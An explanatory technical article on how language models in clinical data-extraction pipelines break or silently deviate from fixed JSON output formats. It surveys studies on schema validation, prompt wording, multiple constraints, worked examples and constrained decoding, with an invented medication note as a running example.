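# Fixed output formats for language models in clinical pipelines: list lengths, quoting rules and silent deviation

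## What a fixed output format does in a clinical pipeline, and what silent deviation is

A large language model is a program that continues text. Hospitals and clinical researchers use these models to turn notes, reports and letters into data that other software can store, search and count. The prompt, which is the set of instructions given to the model, therefore usually specifies the form of the answer as well as the question. A format constraint is a rule about that form. It may specify the fields an answer must have, the values a field may take, the number of items in a list, or that evidence must be copied word for word from the source. Software can check whether an answer follows these rules much more easily than whether it is true.

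In much of this work, the model fills in forms. Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, had a model read German radiotherapy notes and fill in case report forms, the standard forms a clinical study uses to record data on each patient. Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, built a system that extracts data from free-text medical reports for uses such as disease registries and labelling biobank samples. In the British health service, *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a model that reviews a patient's medicines and lists any issues, with evidence for each.

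A doctor can read "carries on with metformin, came off the statin in March" and know what the patient takes, but a program that counts patients on statins needs rows and columns. The medication records in *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) are typical. Each row has a drug name, a code from the drug catalogue RxNorm, a prescription date and a status, either "active" or "completed". Such rows may be out of date. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (2026) points out that outpatient notes often record that a patient started, stopped or paused a drug when the structured history from the same visit does not. So there is good reason to have a model read the notes, and its answer then has to fit the format of the rows.

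In *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that malformed output can interrupt later processing, require manual intervention, or make retry and fallback code necessary. They treat structural reliability and the clinical quality of the content as related but separate things to measure.

### JSON, schemas and a running example

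Most of these pipelines exchange data in JSON, a plain-text notation. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) sets out its rules. An object holds pairs of names and values inside curly brackets. An array is an ordered list inside square brackets. A string is text between double quotation marks. The other possible values are numbers, true, false and null.

Take an invented clinic note:

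> Type 2 diabetes and hypertension. Takes metformin 500 mg twice daily. Takes lisinopril 10 mg every morning. Stopped atorvastatin in March because of muscle pain.

The prompt asks for exactly three current medications, each with a sentence copied in double quotes from the note. In JSON the quotation marks come for free, since every string has them. A developer can write most of this request down as a schema, a machine-readable statement of the format constraints:

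```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "current_medications": {
      "type": "array",
      "minItems": 3,
      "maxItems": 3,
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "drug":  { "type": "string" },
          "quote": { "type": "string" }
        },
        "required": ["drug", "quote"]
      }
    }
  },
  "required": ["current_medications"]
}
```

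The keywords come from JSON Schema, the usual language for this purpose, and *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2020) defines them. `type` fixes the kind of value, `required` lists the names an object must contain, and `minItems` and `maxItems` bound the length of an array, so setting both to 3 requires exactly three items. `enum` restricts a value to a fixed set, such as "active" and "completed" for a status field. JSON is valid against a schema if every part of it satisfies every constraint that applies to that part.

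The schema requires `quote` to be a string but accepts one that appears nowhere in the note. It requires three drugs but has no keyword for "current". It also can't express some rules that a developer could state exactly. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) notes that developers can use Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, to write validators that check whether fields agree or whether one field's value appears in another field's list, but these checks have no JSON Schema counterpart. For example, in Murin's *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), the main reason for a hospital admission has to be one of the reasons the model has already listed for the same patient, and ordinary program code has to check this.

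The `format` keyword can mark a string as a date, but under the specification a validator doesn't check the date unless someone turns that check on. The `default` keyword can record a value for a missing field, but it doesn't fill the field in. If a default value appears in the data, the model or some other code put it there.

### One note, stage by stage

*Development and Validation of a Generative Artificial Intelligence-Based Pipeline* (Odisho, 2026) describes a complete pipeline at the University of California, San Francisco, that extracts data from prostate scan reports for a research database. The medication note would pass through much the same stages.

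A program first fetches the report from the database and inserts its full text into a stored template. The template holds the task, the JSON schema for the reply, and a plain-language instruction for each of sixteen clinical fields. Some hospitals process the report before this step. The pipeline in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* converts PDF documents to text, splits them at their headings, and gives the model only the section relevant to each item. This keeps the input short, but if the splitting puts the line about atorvastatin in the wrong section, the model never receives it.

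The model then writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text the model uses for the next step. The same process produces brackets, quotation marks and drug names such as "metformin", so the model can omit a bracket as well as a drug.

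Yang and colleagues compare two ways of dealing with this. In a prompt-only format, the schema appears only in the prompt, and the model can still break it. In an enforced format, the software that runs the model also receives the schema and applies it during generation. *ExtractBench* (2026) explains that this is usually done by compiling the schema into a grammar that restricts which tokens are available at each step. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, a reply can still fail to follow the schema if the model refuses the request for safety reasons or the reply is cut off at the length limit.

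The parser then turns the reply from a string of characters into objects and arrays that a program can handle. If the text isn't JSON, a strict parser stops with an error. The validator compares the parsed reply with the schema. The San Francisco pipeline retries a failed request up to five times, with pauses that double up to 30 seconds, then logs the failure and puts the report back in the queue. Murin's pipeline instead marks rejected records as parse failures and leaves them out of the later analysis.

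An update command writes each value from a valid reply into its database column. After that, a wrong value looks like any other. If the model wrote atorvastatin for a patient who takes metformin, a researcher who counts statin users will include that patient.

In the last stage, a person checks the output. Researchers in San Francisco have a screen for comparing extracted values with the source report. *Who Fails Where?* (2026), on ultrasound reports, describes an interface that links each field to the passage it came from, so that a reader can correct the value before export. *Real-time structuring of the clinical information section for dopamine transporter SPECT reporting*, on one kind of brain scan, makes physician review a condition of use because an omission or invention in the structured text could affect how the scan is read. How many errors this check catches depends on whether the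 reader opens the note or only looks at the table.

### Format against content

Suppose the model returns the two drugs the patient takes:

```json
{"current_medications": [
  {"drug": "metformin",
   "quote": "Takes metformin 500 mg twice daily."},
  {"drug": "lisinopril",
   "quote": "Takes lisinopril 10 mg every morning."}
]}
```

Every word of this is right, and the validator rejects it, because the list has two items and the schema requires three. Now suppose the model returns the same list with one more entry:

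```json
{"drug": "atorvastatin",
 "quote": "Stopped atorvastatin in March because of muscle pain."}
```

The count is now three, and both fields are present and are strings. A verbatim check, in which software searches the note for the quoted passage, would also succeed because the sentence is there. The output passes every format check but records the patient as taking a drug that the quoted sentence shows they no longer take. No program in the pipeline interprets the quote.

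Format and content can thus go wrong independently, which gives four combinations:

| | Content right | Content wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Format valid** | Three current drugs, each with a sentence that supports it. Impossible for this note, which has only two. | Metformin, lisinopril and atorvastatin, each with a real sentence from the note. |
| **Format not valid** | Metformin and lisinopril only: two items where the schema requires three. | Metformin and atorvastatin only: the count is wrong, and so is one of the drugs. |

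As the top left cell shows, no output for this patient is both valid and right, because whoever wrote "exactly three" wrongly assumed that every patient would have at least three true items. The model can either break the rule or use padding, which means filling the list with an entry that isn't a true item. The prompt in the NHS medication study instead tells the model to return an empty array if it finds no issues.

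Everyday errors fit the table too. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) sorts failures into categories, among them text that isn't JSON, JSON that violates the schema, correct structure with a wrong value, and the right value in the wrong type, such as the text "42" where the schema requires the number 42. This last error belongs with the two-item list at the bottom left, because a validator rejects it although a person would see nothing wrong.

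A loud failure is an output that breaks the format in a way the software detects and reports, such as the two-item list. A silent deviation, such as the list with atorvastatin, is a departure from the prompt's instructions that no check in the pipeline reports, so the output enters the data as if it were correct.

Software engineers have concepts closely related to silent deviation. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with programs that query other programs, and defines a silent failure as a response with a success status whose content does not answer the request. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, a study of one personal-assistant system, counts cases in which a component registered an error but no person received it in a form they could act on. The atorvastatin case fits the first definition better, because the software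 ran normally and no component raised an error.

Whether an output is silent or loud depends on the pipeline as well as on its cell in the table. An invalid output (bottom row) is loud only if a program checks it and reports the error. If a developer added a rule that flags any quote containing the word "stopped", the atorvastatin entry (top right cell) would become loud without any change to the model. A test result therefore describes a configuration rather than the model alone. A configuration is one combination of model version, prompt, message layout, schema, decoder settings (which control how the software picks tokens) and parser.

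### Where silent deviations come from

A wrong row in the database does not show where the error came from. The model may have written the wrong value, the parser may have altered a correct reply, or the pipeline may have supplied a value itself. These errors need different fixes, since a better model will not repair a faulty parser. Telling them apart requires keeping the model's raw reply.

The most familiar source of silent deviation is the model's own content. The atorvastatin error was an addition, but omissions are at least as hard to see. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset that a model extracted from hospital discharge summaries, includes a case in which the summary lists sliding-scale insulin (doses that follow the blood sugar reading) among the medications on admission, but the extracted list has no insulin. If a schema allows lists of any length, a list with one drug missing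 is as valid as the full one. Enforcing the format doesn't prevent this, and OpenAI's guide warns that schema-conforming output "can still contain mistakes". The guide adds that the model always tries to follow the schema, which can lead it to invent content when the input is unrelated to the fields.

Parsers can also lose data when they guess at or repair the model's output. JSON's rules say that the names within an object should be unique, but they don't specify what a parser must do when they aren't. Bray reports that many parsers keep the last value and drop the earlier ones. Suppose the model leaves out the brackets between two entries and writes a single object with `drug` and `quote` twice, first for metformin and then for lisinopril. Such a parser returns only lisinopril, although the model also named metformin correctly, and the result is valid if the schema has no rule about the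 count. A program that repairs a truncated reply by adding the missing closing brackets carries the same risk, because the shortened list then looks complete.

Parsers that identify fields by position are worse still. One in Wu's system assigned each line in a group to a field according to its order. The model occasionally omitted a line, which moved every later field up by one, and users received messages with a separator mark where the title should have been. That error was easy to spot, but in a medication table the same error could put one drug's dose beside another drug's name, and both cells would look normal.

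A default value stands in for a missing answer. Nachbar and colleagues instructed their model to give a set value whenever it could not find the information in the note. For dates, this value appears in the output as 1 January 1901. One test patient had that date in the output, although the reference record gave a diagnosis date of 1 January 2024. The researchers knew the code and scored such cases separately. An analyst who later receives the table without that explanation has a correctly formatted date that is wrong by more than a century, and could notice the error. A default of "no" or "none" offers no such clue, and it turns a gap in the note into a negative finding about the patient. Murin's schema avoids the problem by giving each clinical flag three values: "yes", "no" for an explicit denial in the note, and "not_documented" for information missing from the note.

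Defaults can also hide failures. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a model checks clinical notes for missing facts, and a reply that the software can't parse counts as "not flagged". The researchers log each such failure. In a hospital system with the same rule but no log, a nonsense reply would look the same as a reply that found nothing wrong. In an example from Wu, a call to the model failed, and a fallback script assembled a weekly review from leftover headings and recorded in the status file that the model had produced it. The result looked plausible enough to go unnoticed for weeks.

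## How models break a format that is only stated in the prompt

Take a simple request about the clinic note, in a prompt-only format: for each drug, return an object with two keys, `drug` and `status`, where the status is either "active" or "completed". A model can get the answer right and still fail by wrapping it:

~~~text
```json
{"drug": "metformin", "status": "active"}
```
~~~

The lines of backticks are a code fence from Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text. A chat window displays the text between them as a block of code, but a strict JSON parser fails at the first backtick.

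Other common faults look like this:

| Fault | Specimen | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the object | `Here is the medication: {"drug": "metformin", "status": "active"}` | Parser |
| Missing key | `{"drug": "metformin"}` | Validator |
| Wrong key | `{"medication": "metformin", "status": "active"}` | Validator |
| Copy of the schema | `{"type": "object", "properties": {"drug": {"type": "string"}}}` | Validator |
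| Overlong field | `{"drug": "metformin 500 mg twice daily", "status": "active"}` | Validator, if the schema limits `drug` to 20 characters |
| Value outside the allowed set | `{"drug": "metformin", "status": "current"}` | Validator |

A person would accept most of these replies, since only the missing key and the copied schema lose any information. Strict software rejects them all, so the failures are easy to notice. The wrong key could still go unnoticed if the developer forgot to list `drug` as required, because Pydantic's default settings would ignore the unknown key `medication` and accept an object with no drug in it.

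### Nine models, 3,997 attempts

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Amit Verma counted faults like these in nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. Each model answered questions in three steps. It listed the people, places and things in the question, gathered facts about them, and wrote an answer. The prompt for each step contained that step's own schema in full and an instruction to return only JSON, without code fences. Pydantic checked each reply, and a program sent failed replies back with the error message up to three times. Each reply counts as one attempt.

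The questions came from HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, and FinanceBench, a set about company finances. None of the tasks is clinical, and Verma did not score whether the answers were right.

Of the 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed. Code fences accounted for 681 of the failures, overlong fields for 263, and identifiers that broke a naming rule for 126. Models returned a copy of the schema 38 times, put text before the object nine times and chose a value outside the allowed set eight times. One reply was empty. The models almost never left out a required key.

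The naming rule required each identifier to start with a lower-case letter and to contain 3 to 31 lower-case letters, digits or underscores. For a street address, one GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue`, which starts with a digit. The name matches the address, and the prompt did not say how to handle an address. A clinical schema with the same rule would reject `5_fluorouracil`, a reasonable identifier for a common cancer drug.

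The models differed enormously. These are the results on the main version of the schemas:

| Model | Attempts | Failed | Commonest fault (share of that model's failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,329 | 66.1% | Code fence (72.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 313 | 21.4% | Code fence (61.2%) |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 16.0% | Copy of the schema (72.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 178 | 15.7% | Overlong field (64.3%) |
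| GPT-4o mini | 242 | 13.6% | Identifier (66.7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 266 | 5.3% | Identifier (85.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 265 | 4.9% | Overlong field (76.9%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 266 | 4.1% | Identifier (72.7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 3.5% | Identifier (88.9%) |

Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. All 475 of its first replies failed because they had a code fence, which the prompt had forbidden. Without Haiku, the overall failure rate drops from 28.2% to 9.3%. The shares in the lower rows are based on very few failures, only nine for GPT-5.6 Sol.

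A hospital that upgrades its model may remove one formatting fault and introduce another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never produced a fence in 502 attempts, but its successor, Sonnet 5, often did. Copying the schema was GPT-4o's main fault, and none of the GPT-5.6 models did it.

### What a single validity rate hides

Developers usually summarise a pipeline with its validity rate, the share of outputs that pass, but this rate doesn't show what to fix. Three models each fail on about 15% of outputs, for different main reasons. GPT-4o mini needs a clearer naming rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 needs a looser length limit or shorter answers, and GPT-4o has to stop returning the blank form.

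The failure rate can also stay about the same while the types of failure change. Claude Sonnet 5 failed on 21.6% of attempts with the Wikipedia questions and 21.1% with the finance questions. Fences made up 81.4% of its failures on the Wikipedia questions but 25.0% on the finance questions, where overlong fields were the most common failure.

A code fence can hide other faults, because a parser that stops at a backtick never reaches the fields. When Verma removed the fence from all 681 fenced outputs and validated them again, only 327 (48.0%) passed. Among the other 354 outputs, 327 had an overlong field, 26 had a bad identifier and one lacked a required key. Removing the fence was enough to fix most of Claude Sonnet 5's fenced outputs (37 of 41) but fewer than half of Haiku's (290 of 640).

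Some failures are due more to how the schema was written than to the model. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 28 failures, 18 were overlong fields, most of them only slightly over the limit. One notes field had a limit of 250 characters, and the eight texts that exceeded it ran from 251 to 315. When Verma validated the same 178 stored outputs against a schema with higher limits, the number of failures fell from 28 to 10. There may be a good reason for a limit, such as the width of a database column, but a developer can measure how long the outputs are before choosing the number.

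A badly placed limit can also make error messages misleading. The 31-character limit on identifiers was part of the pattern that described the allowed characters, so Pydantic reported overlong identifiers as pattern errors. Verma tried the obvious fix, allowing more kinds of character, with two GPT-5.6 models. Identifiers with a leading digit no longer failed, but overlong ones still did.

### Evidence from clinical notes

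Clinical text causes further format errors because it contains many values that look like numbers but aren't. In *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025) tested seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models extracted data from 105 de-identified hospital notes and wrote it in JSON, XML (which puts values between named tags) or YAML (which relies on indentation).

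The researchers used two kinds of prompt. An open prompt told the model to extract everything in the note, with no schema. A targeted prompt named one category: medications, symptoms or demographics. The table gives the lowest and highest share of outputs that a standard parser could read, across the seven models:

| Notation | Open prompt | Targeted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 59.8–100% | 94.4–100% |
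| XML | 39.3–61.7% | 81.6–98.4% |
| YAML | 23.4–52.3% | 75.1–97.8% |

These figures aren't comparable with Verma's. There was no schema to check against, so an output only had to be readable to pass. Code fences, the most common fault in Verma's counts, weren't a fault here because the prompts asked for them and the software removed them.

Prompt type mattered much more than model size. Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was 0.42 for prompt type and 0.11 for model size. The 14-billion-parameter models averaged 90.3% across all conditions and the 3- to 4-billion-parameter models averaged 80.9%, but there were large exceptions. With the open prompt and JSON, Qwen3-4B scored 95.3%, while Llama-3.1-8B, which is twice its size, scored 59.8%.

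Longer notes failed slightly more often, but the correlation was weak (−0.08), and the type of note explains part of the pattern. Discharge summaries were the longest, averaging about 1,300 words. Compared with nursing notes of equal length, however, discharge summaries parsed more often and physician notes less often. Neveditsin and colleagues read the notes and found that discharge summaries follow templates with regular headings, whereas physician notes contain laboratory results in dense strings of numbers, units and symbols.

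The JSON broke at those strings. Typical faults were `"blood_pressure": 128/68` and `"dose": 300mg`. Both values may be correct, but a JSON number can't contain a slash or a unit, so each needs quotation marks. Some of the YAML failures may be specific to research data, because de-identified notes have placeholders such as `[**Doctor Last Name**]` that a hospital's live notes wouldn't contain. A YAML parser reads the asterisks as a command.

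Some outputs failed because the model got stuck repeating itself. One model, for example, wrote "Hepatic dysfunction" over and over. The software found no complete object in 221 outputs, and in 218 of these the model was stuck in such a loop. Failures were much rarer with targeted prompts than with open ones, but loops made up nearly half of them, compared with a small part of the failures with open prompts.

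Hartnett, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information*. Two doctors wrote five fictional notes, and five local models of 7 to 20 billion parameters had to return each note's diagnoses and billing codes in a simple JSON structure. Mistral 7B got the format right every time. DeepSeek-R1 8B and Phi-4 always added a code fence. Llama 3.2 left out commas in two of its five replies. Two models adapted to medicine did worse. Medllama2 replied conversationally without any JSON, and Meditron sometimes invented its own structure. Five notes are too few to estimate reliably how often these failures occur.

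In the researchers' most useful test, which had nothing to do with medicine, the prompt told the model to copy the whole note word for word into one of the fields, and they measured how closely the copy matched the original. In the runs with worked examples, Llama 3.2, Mistral and Phi-4 scored about 96%, and the remaining differences seem to have been in spacing. DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.5% and Gemma 3 270M, a tiny model, scored 31.9%. Both had summarised the note instead of copying it, and in one case DeepSeek-R1 wrote only three dots.

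In these runs the researchers also enforced the format, and every output was valid. The schema only required the summary to be a string, so three dots passed, and only comparison with the original exposed the deviation. Hartnett and colleagues recommend having ordinary code insert the note, which is faster and can't introduce this error. This isn't possible when the model has to choose which sentence to quote.

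Both clinical studies used small models, though much larger ones are available. The GPT-5.6 models failed on at most 5.3% of attempts in Verma's test, which had stricter rules, so the small models' parse rates are a poor guide to how a leading commercial model would perform in a hospital. Those rates are still relevant to hospitals that keep patient data on their own machines and have modest hardware.

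### What the prompt changes

The name of a field can change what a model puts in it. Hartnett and colleagues first called one field `chief_complaint_code`, and most models left it blank or filled it with random numbers. After the researchers renamed it `diagnostic_codes`, nearly every reply had something that looked like a billing code, but most of these codes were wrong. By the researchers' count, the success rate without worked examples was 12%.

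Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, studied wording more systematically. They gave models 100 short questions and varied only the sentence that fixed the length of the answer. Nine models received these four versions, three times for each question:

| Instruction | Answers with the right number of words |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% |
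| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% |

All four instructions mean the same thing. Length, word order and phrasing all seem to affect the results. The third version is affirmative and does almost as badly as the last, so the word "avoid" alone doesn't seem to explain the last result. Human readers had much less trouble. Five people judged a set of such instructions, and for every wording they took the instruction to require exactly N words in at least 90% of cases.

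The effect was reversed for JSON. Zhan and colleagues asked six models for an object with certain keys and no other text, and the "avoid" version did best, with 20.6% of outputs valid against 13.1% for the plain instruction. Nearly all the failures were outputs that a parser couldn't read, and wrong keys were rare. Results varied widely between models. With the "avoid" wording, GPT-4o mini rose from 7.0% to 55.0% and DeepSeek Chat fell from 70.7% to 62.3%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no valid outputs with any wording. Developers therefore can't safely borrow a phrase from someone else's test and have to test the wording on the model that will receive it.

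Stronger warnings against code fences may help somewhat. Verma tried a prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 with the requirements in capitals and a warning that any reply beginning with backticks would be rejected. Fences appeared in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 49.0% under the normal prompt. The share of overlong fields did not rise when Verma included those inside fences, although it rose slightly when they were left out. The test was small, and Verma ran the versions at different times on partly different questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

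The layout of the messages is also a prompt design choice, and the next section covers it using a study of Taiwanese admission notes.

#### Many constraints at once

A clinical prompt usually has several rules. The medication request from the clinic note, for example, fixes the number of items, the keys, the quotation marks and the copying of evidence. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested the effect of adding more rules. Fifteen models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 constraints at a time, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, a forbidden word or a required table, and software checked every constraint.

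Each added constraint lowered the average chance of meeting any single one by about 8%. With *k* constraints, the average pass rate for each was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1).

For eight constraints this gives about 41%, which matches what Vasileva observed. The share of texts that met all eight was only 5.7%. The gap is mostly a matter of multiplication. If a model follows each of eight rules 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it follows all eight only 0.95^8, or 66%, of the time. Vasileva found that failures were indeed nearly independent. (Multiplying 41% by itself eight times would give less than 0.1%, so 5.7% may look high. One reason is that the average combines strong models, which often succeed, with weak ones, which almost never do.)

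The best model, GPT-5.5, met all the constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the fifteen models fell below half with three or fewer constraints. Telling three of the models to plan before writing did not help.

A schema with sixteen fields can still be workable. Some of Vasileva's constraints are deliberately awkward, such as writing sentences that read the same backwards. Performance fell most under load on constraints that required the model to keep track of something throughout the text. Models always wrote the right number of sentences when that was the only rule, but averaged only 54% across all the conditions. They included certain required words 98% of the time when that was the only rule, and 80% on average. Writing the right key names is more like including required words, and a model that does it almost perfectly can do it many times in a row. Meeting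 counts and length limits is more like writing a set number of sentences.

#### Worked examples

Many developers show the model a few finished answers. Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, extracted symptoms and vaccinations from Japanese primary care notes. They planned to compare prompts with and without examples, but dropped the comparison because the outputs without examples broke the JSON format too often to score reliably. They then put 18 examples in the prompt, chosen so that every item was marked present at least once. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) and Google's Gemma 2. Both are old now, and the researchers give no figure for how often the format broke.

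Their prompt also weakens the format by telling the model to skip any item that is missing from the note or that it isn't sure about. A reply without the key "headache" is still valid JSON, but it can mean that the note doesn't mention a headache, that the model was uncertain, or that the model overlooked it.

Examples can also do harm. Hartnett and colleagues gave their local models two complete notes with the correct answers. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 sometimes returned one of those answers instead of answering for the new note. This error is dangerous because the output has the right form but describes another patient. Accuracy on billing codes also fell slightly.

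The two findings are consistent if examples teach a model the form of an answer but a weak model also copies their content. Verma's test with Claude Haiku 4.5 suggests a safer kind of example. One version of the prompt showed a tiny object with made-up field names, once without a fence and once with a fence and a note that the fence was wrong. Fences fell to 25.0% of attempts, and the example contained no facts to copy. The test of that version has the same weaknesses as the test of stronger warnings, and none of these studies tried it on clinical notes.

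### Near-perfect format, wrong values

Under good conditions, the leading models now rarely break the format. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (April 2026) gave 21 models short passages from Wikipedia, a question and a schema that was stated only in the prompt. GPT-5.4 produced valid output for 99.97% of 5,000 questions, and the median model for 97.5%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's results varied with the test conditions. It reached 98.4% in this benchmark, while 84.3% of its attempts were valid in Verma's test. In the JSON test by Zhan and colleagues, none of its outputs were valid under any wording. The tasks, prompts and checks all differed, so each figure applies only to the configuration tested.

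The values inside the JSON were much less reliable than its format. The 21 models each got between 17% and 31% of the individual values wrong. GPT-5.4 followed the format almost flawlessly but got 17.5% of the values wrong, and fewer than half of its answers were correct in every field.

These error rates are somewhat too high. A value had to match the reference exactly, so "United States" counted as wrong where the reference had "American", and a correct list in a different order scored lower. With partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4 scored 88.7%. Invalid outputs also counted as wrong in every value, which inflates the error rate for the weakest model, GPT-OSS-20B, because 13.2% of its outputs weren't readable JSON. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and one of the models they tested was their company's. Still, none of this comes close to explaining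 the gap between 99.97% valid and 82.5% correct.

Models did worse on longer, messier sources. On meeting transcripts, the best model got 23.7% of the values exactly right, and GPT-5.4's share of valid outputs fell to 86.9%. The benchmark has no clinical notes, but a long hospital record is probably more like a transcript than like two paragraphs of Wikipedia. In one transcript, the speakers said a product's target market was people aged 15 to 35. A model returned "25 to 35" in the right field of a valid object.

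## Forcing the format while the text is generated

In *Privacy-preserving large language models for structured medical information retrieval*, Wiest, Ferber and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for JSON about 500 patient histories. The replies had missing brackets and stray characters, so parsers could not read them. The researchers then ran the model in llama.cpp, a program that can restrict the output to a grammar as the model generates it. This technique, called constrained decoding, is the usual way to enforce a format.

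### How the mask works

The software that applies the schema during generation is called an engine. It turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted string of characters. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the loop that then runs for each token:

1. The engine works out which point in the grammar the text has reached.
2. It lists the tokens that could come next without breaking the grammar.
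3. The model computes a probability for every token, as usual.
4. The engine sets the probability of all tokens not on the list to zero (this is the "mask") and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
5. The software picks a token and adds it to the text. The loop ends when it picks the token that marks the end of the output.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a formula for step 4. If P(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, the new probability is

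P′(*t*) = P(*t*) / Z if the grammar allows *t*, and 0 if it doesn't,

where Z is the sum of P over all the allowed tokens.

Suppose a schema has a field for ascites (fluid in the abdomen) that allows only "present" and "absent", and the note reads "Possible ascites, ultrasound pending." With invented probabilities, and each word treated as one token, the step looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | After the mask |
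|---|---|---|
| unclear | 0.70 | 0 |
| present | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| absent | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| all others | 0.04 | 0 |

Here Z is 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26, so the probability of "present" becomes 0.20 / 0.26 = 0.77. The software can never pick a forbidden token, so every finished output fits the grammar. But the probability of "present" has almost quadrupled without any new information about the patient.

If the format had been specified only in the prompt, the model would probably have written "unclear", and the validator would have rejected it, making the error visible. Enforcing the format during generation makes the deviation silent, because the database receives "present" or "absent" with no sign that the model gave most of the probability to another answer.

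The obvious remedy is to allow a third value. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this in *LEAF*, where their schema for extracting 35 symptoms from Chinese respiratory records allowed "present", "absent" and "not mentioned". Their code later converted both "absent" and "not mentioned" to 0, so the feature table lost the distinction.

#### Words of more than one token

The mask also distorts the output because it covers only the next token. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) point out in *The Format Tax* that the engine doesn't account for the tokens that come after it.

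Suppose the model would write "abnormal" with probability 0.5, "present" with 0.3 and "absent" with 0.1, the schema again allows only the last two, and "abnormal" and "absent" both start with the token "ab". That token has a probability of 0.6, and the grammar allows it because "absent" begins that way. After rescaling, "ab" has 0.67 and "present" has 0.33. Only "sent" can follow "ab", so the output is "absent" two times out of three, although the model gave "present" three times the probability of "absent".

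Some newer methods aim to sample whole outputs in the proportions the model gives them, which here would be 75% "present" and 25% "absent". Lee and colleagues note that doing this exactly is intractable in general, so practical methods approximate these proportions.

Numbers carry a similar risk. Geng and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that would write "89,000" in a field that doesn't allow commas. With the comma blocked, the model may write 890000, with the wrong number of zeros. For a platelet count, that would turn a low result into a very high one. If another field follows, the engine could instead accept the comma as the end of the value, because JSON uses commas to separate fields, and record a count of 89.

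#### What the guarantee covers

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't lower the probability of the correct answer if the schema allows that answer and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. At each step, the engine divides the probability of the correct next token by Z, which is never more than 1, so that probability can't fall. If the schema excludes the correct answer, as in the ascites example, masking sets that answer's probability to zero and the proof doesn't apply.

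Even when it applies, the result is weaker than it sounds. In the "ab" example, the probability of "present" rises from 0.30 to 0.33, but that of "absent" rises from 0.10 to 0.67. The proof counts an invalid output as wrong, so replacing "abnormal" with "absent" is no worse by its measure. The difference matters a great deal to a hospital, because a validator reports "abnormal" as an error but accepts a wrong "absent".

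In Wiest and colleagues' tests, well-formed outputs could still be wrong. The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, marked ascites as present for a patient whose history described a "healthy female" with a kidney mass. Only 16% of its positive findings for ascites were right. With the same grammar, the 70-billion-parameter model was right in 44% of its positive findings, and in 79% when the prompt included a worked example. Ascites was rare in these histories, so even a few false alarms made up a large share of the positive findings. *The Structured Output Benchmark* scores values separately from schema compliance because of errors like these.

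### What engines can't enforce

An engine can only enforce the parts of a schema that it supports. Geng and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 real schemas and tested six engines on them. This table gives the results for two groups of schemas from GitHub, a site where programmers share code:

| Engine | Accepted, 10–30 fields | Valid output, 10–30 fields | Accepted, 100–500 fields | Valid output, 100–500 fields |
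|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 85% | 75% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% |

Each percentage is a share of the schemas in its group. The open-source engines ran with a model of only 1 billion parameters, so their figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. The tests date from January 2025, and engines change quickly.

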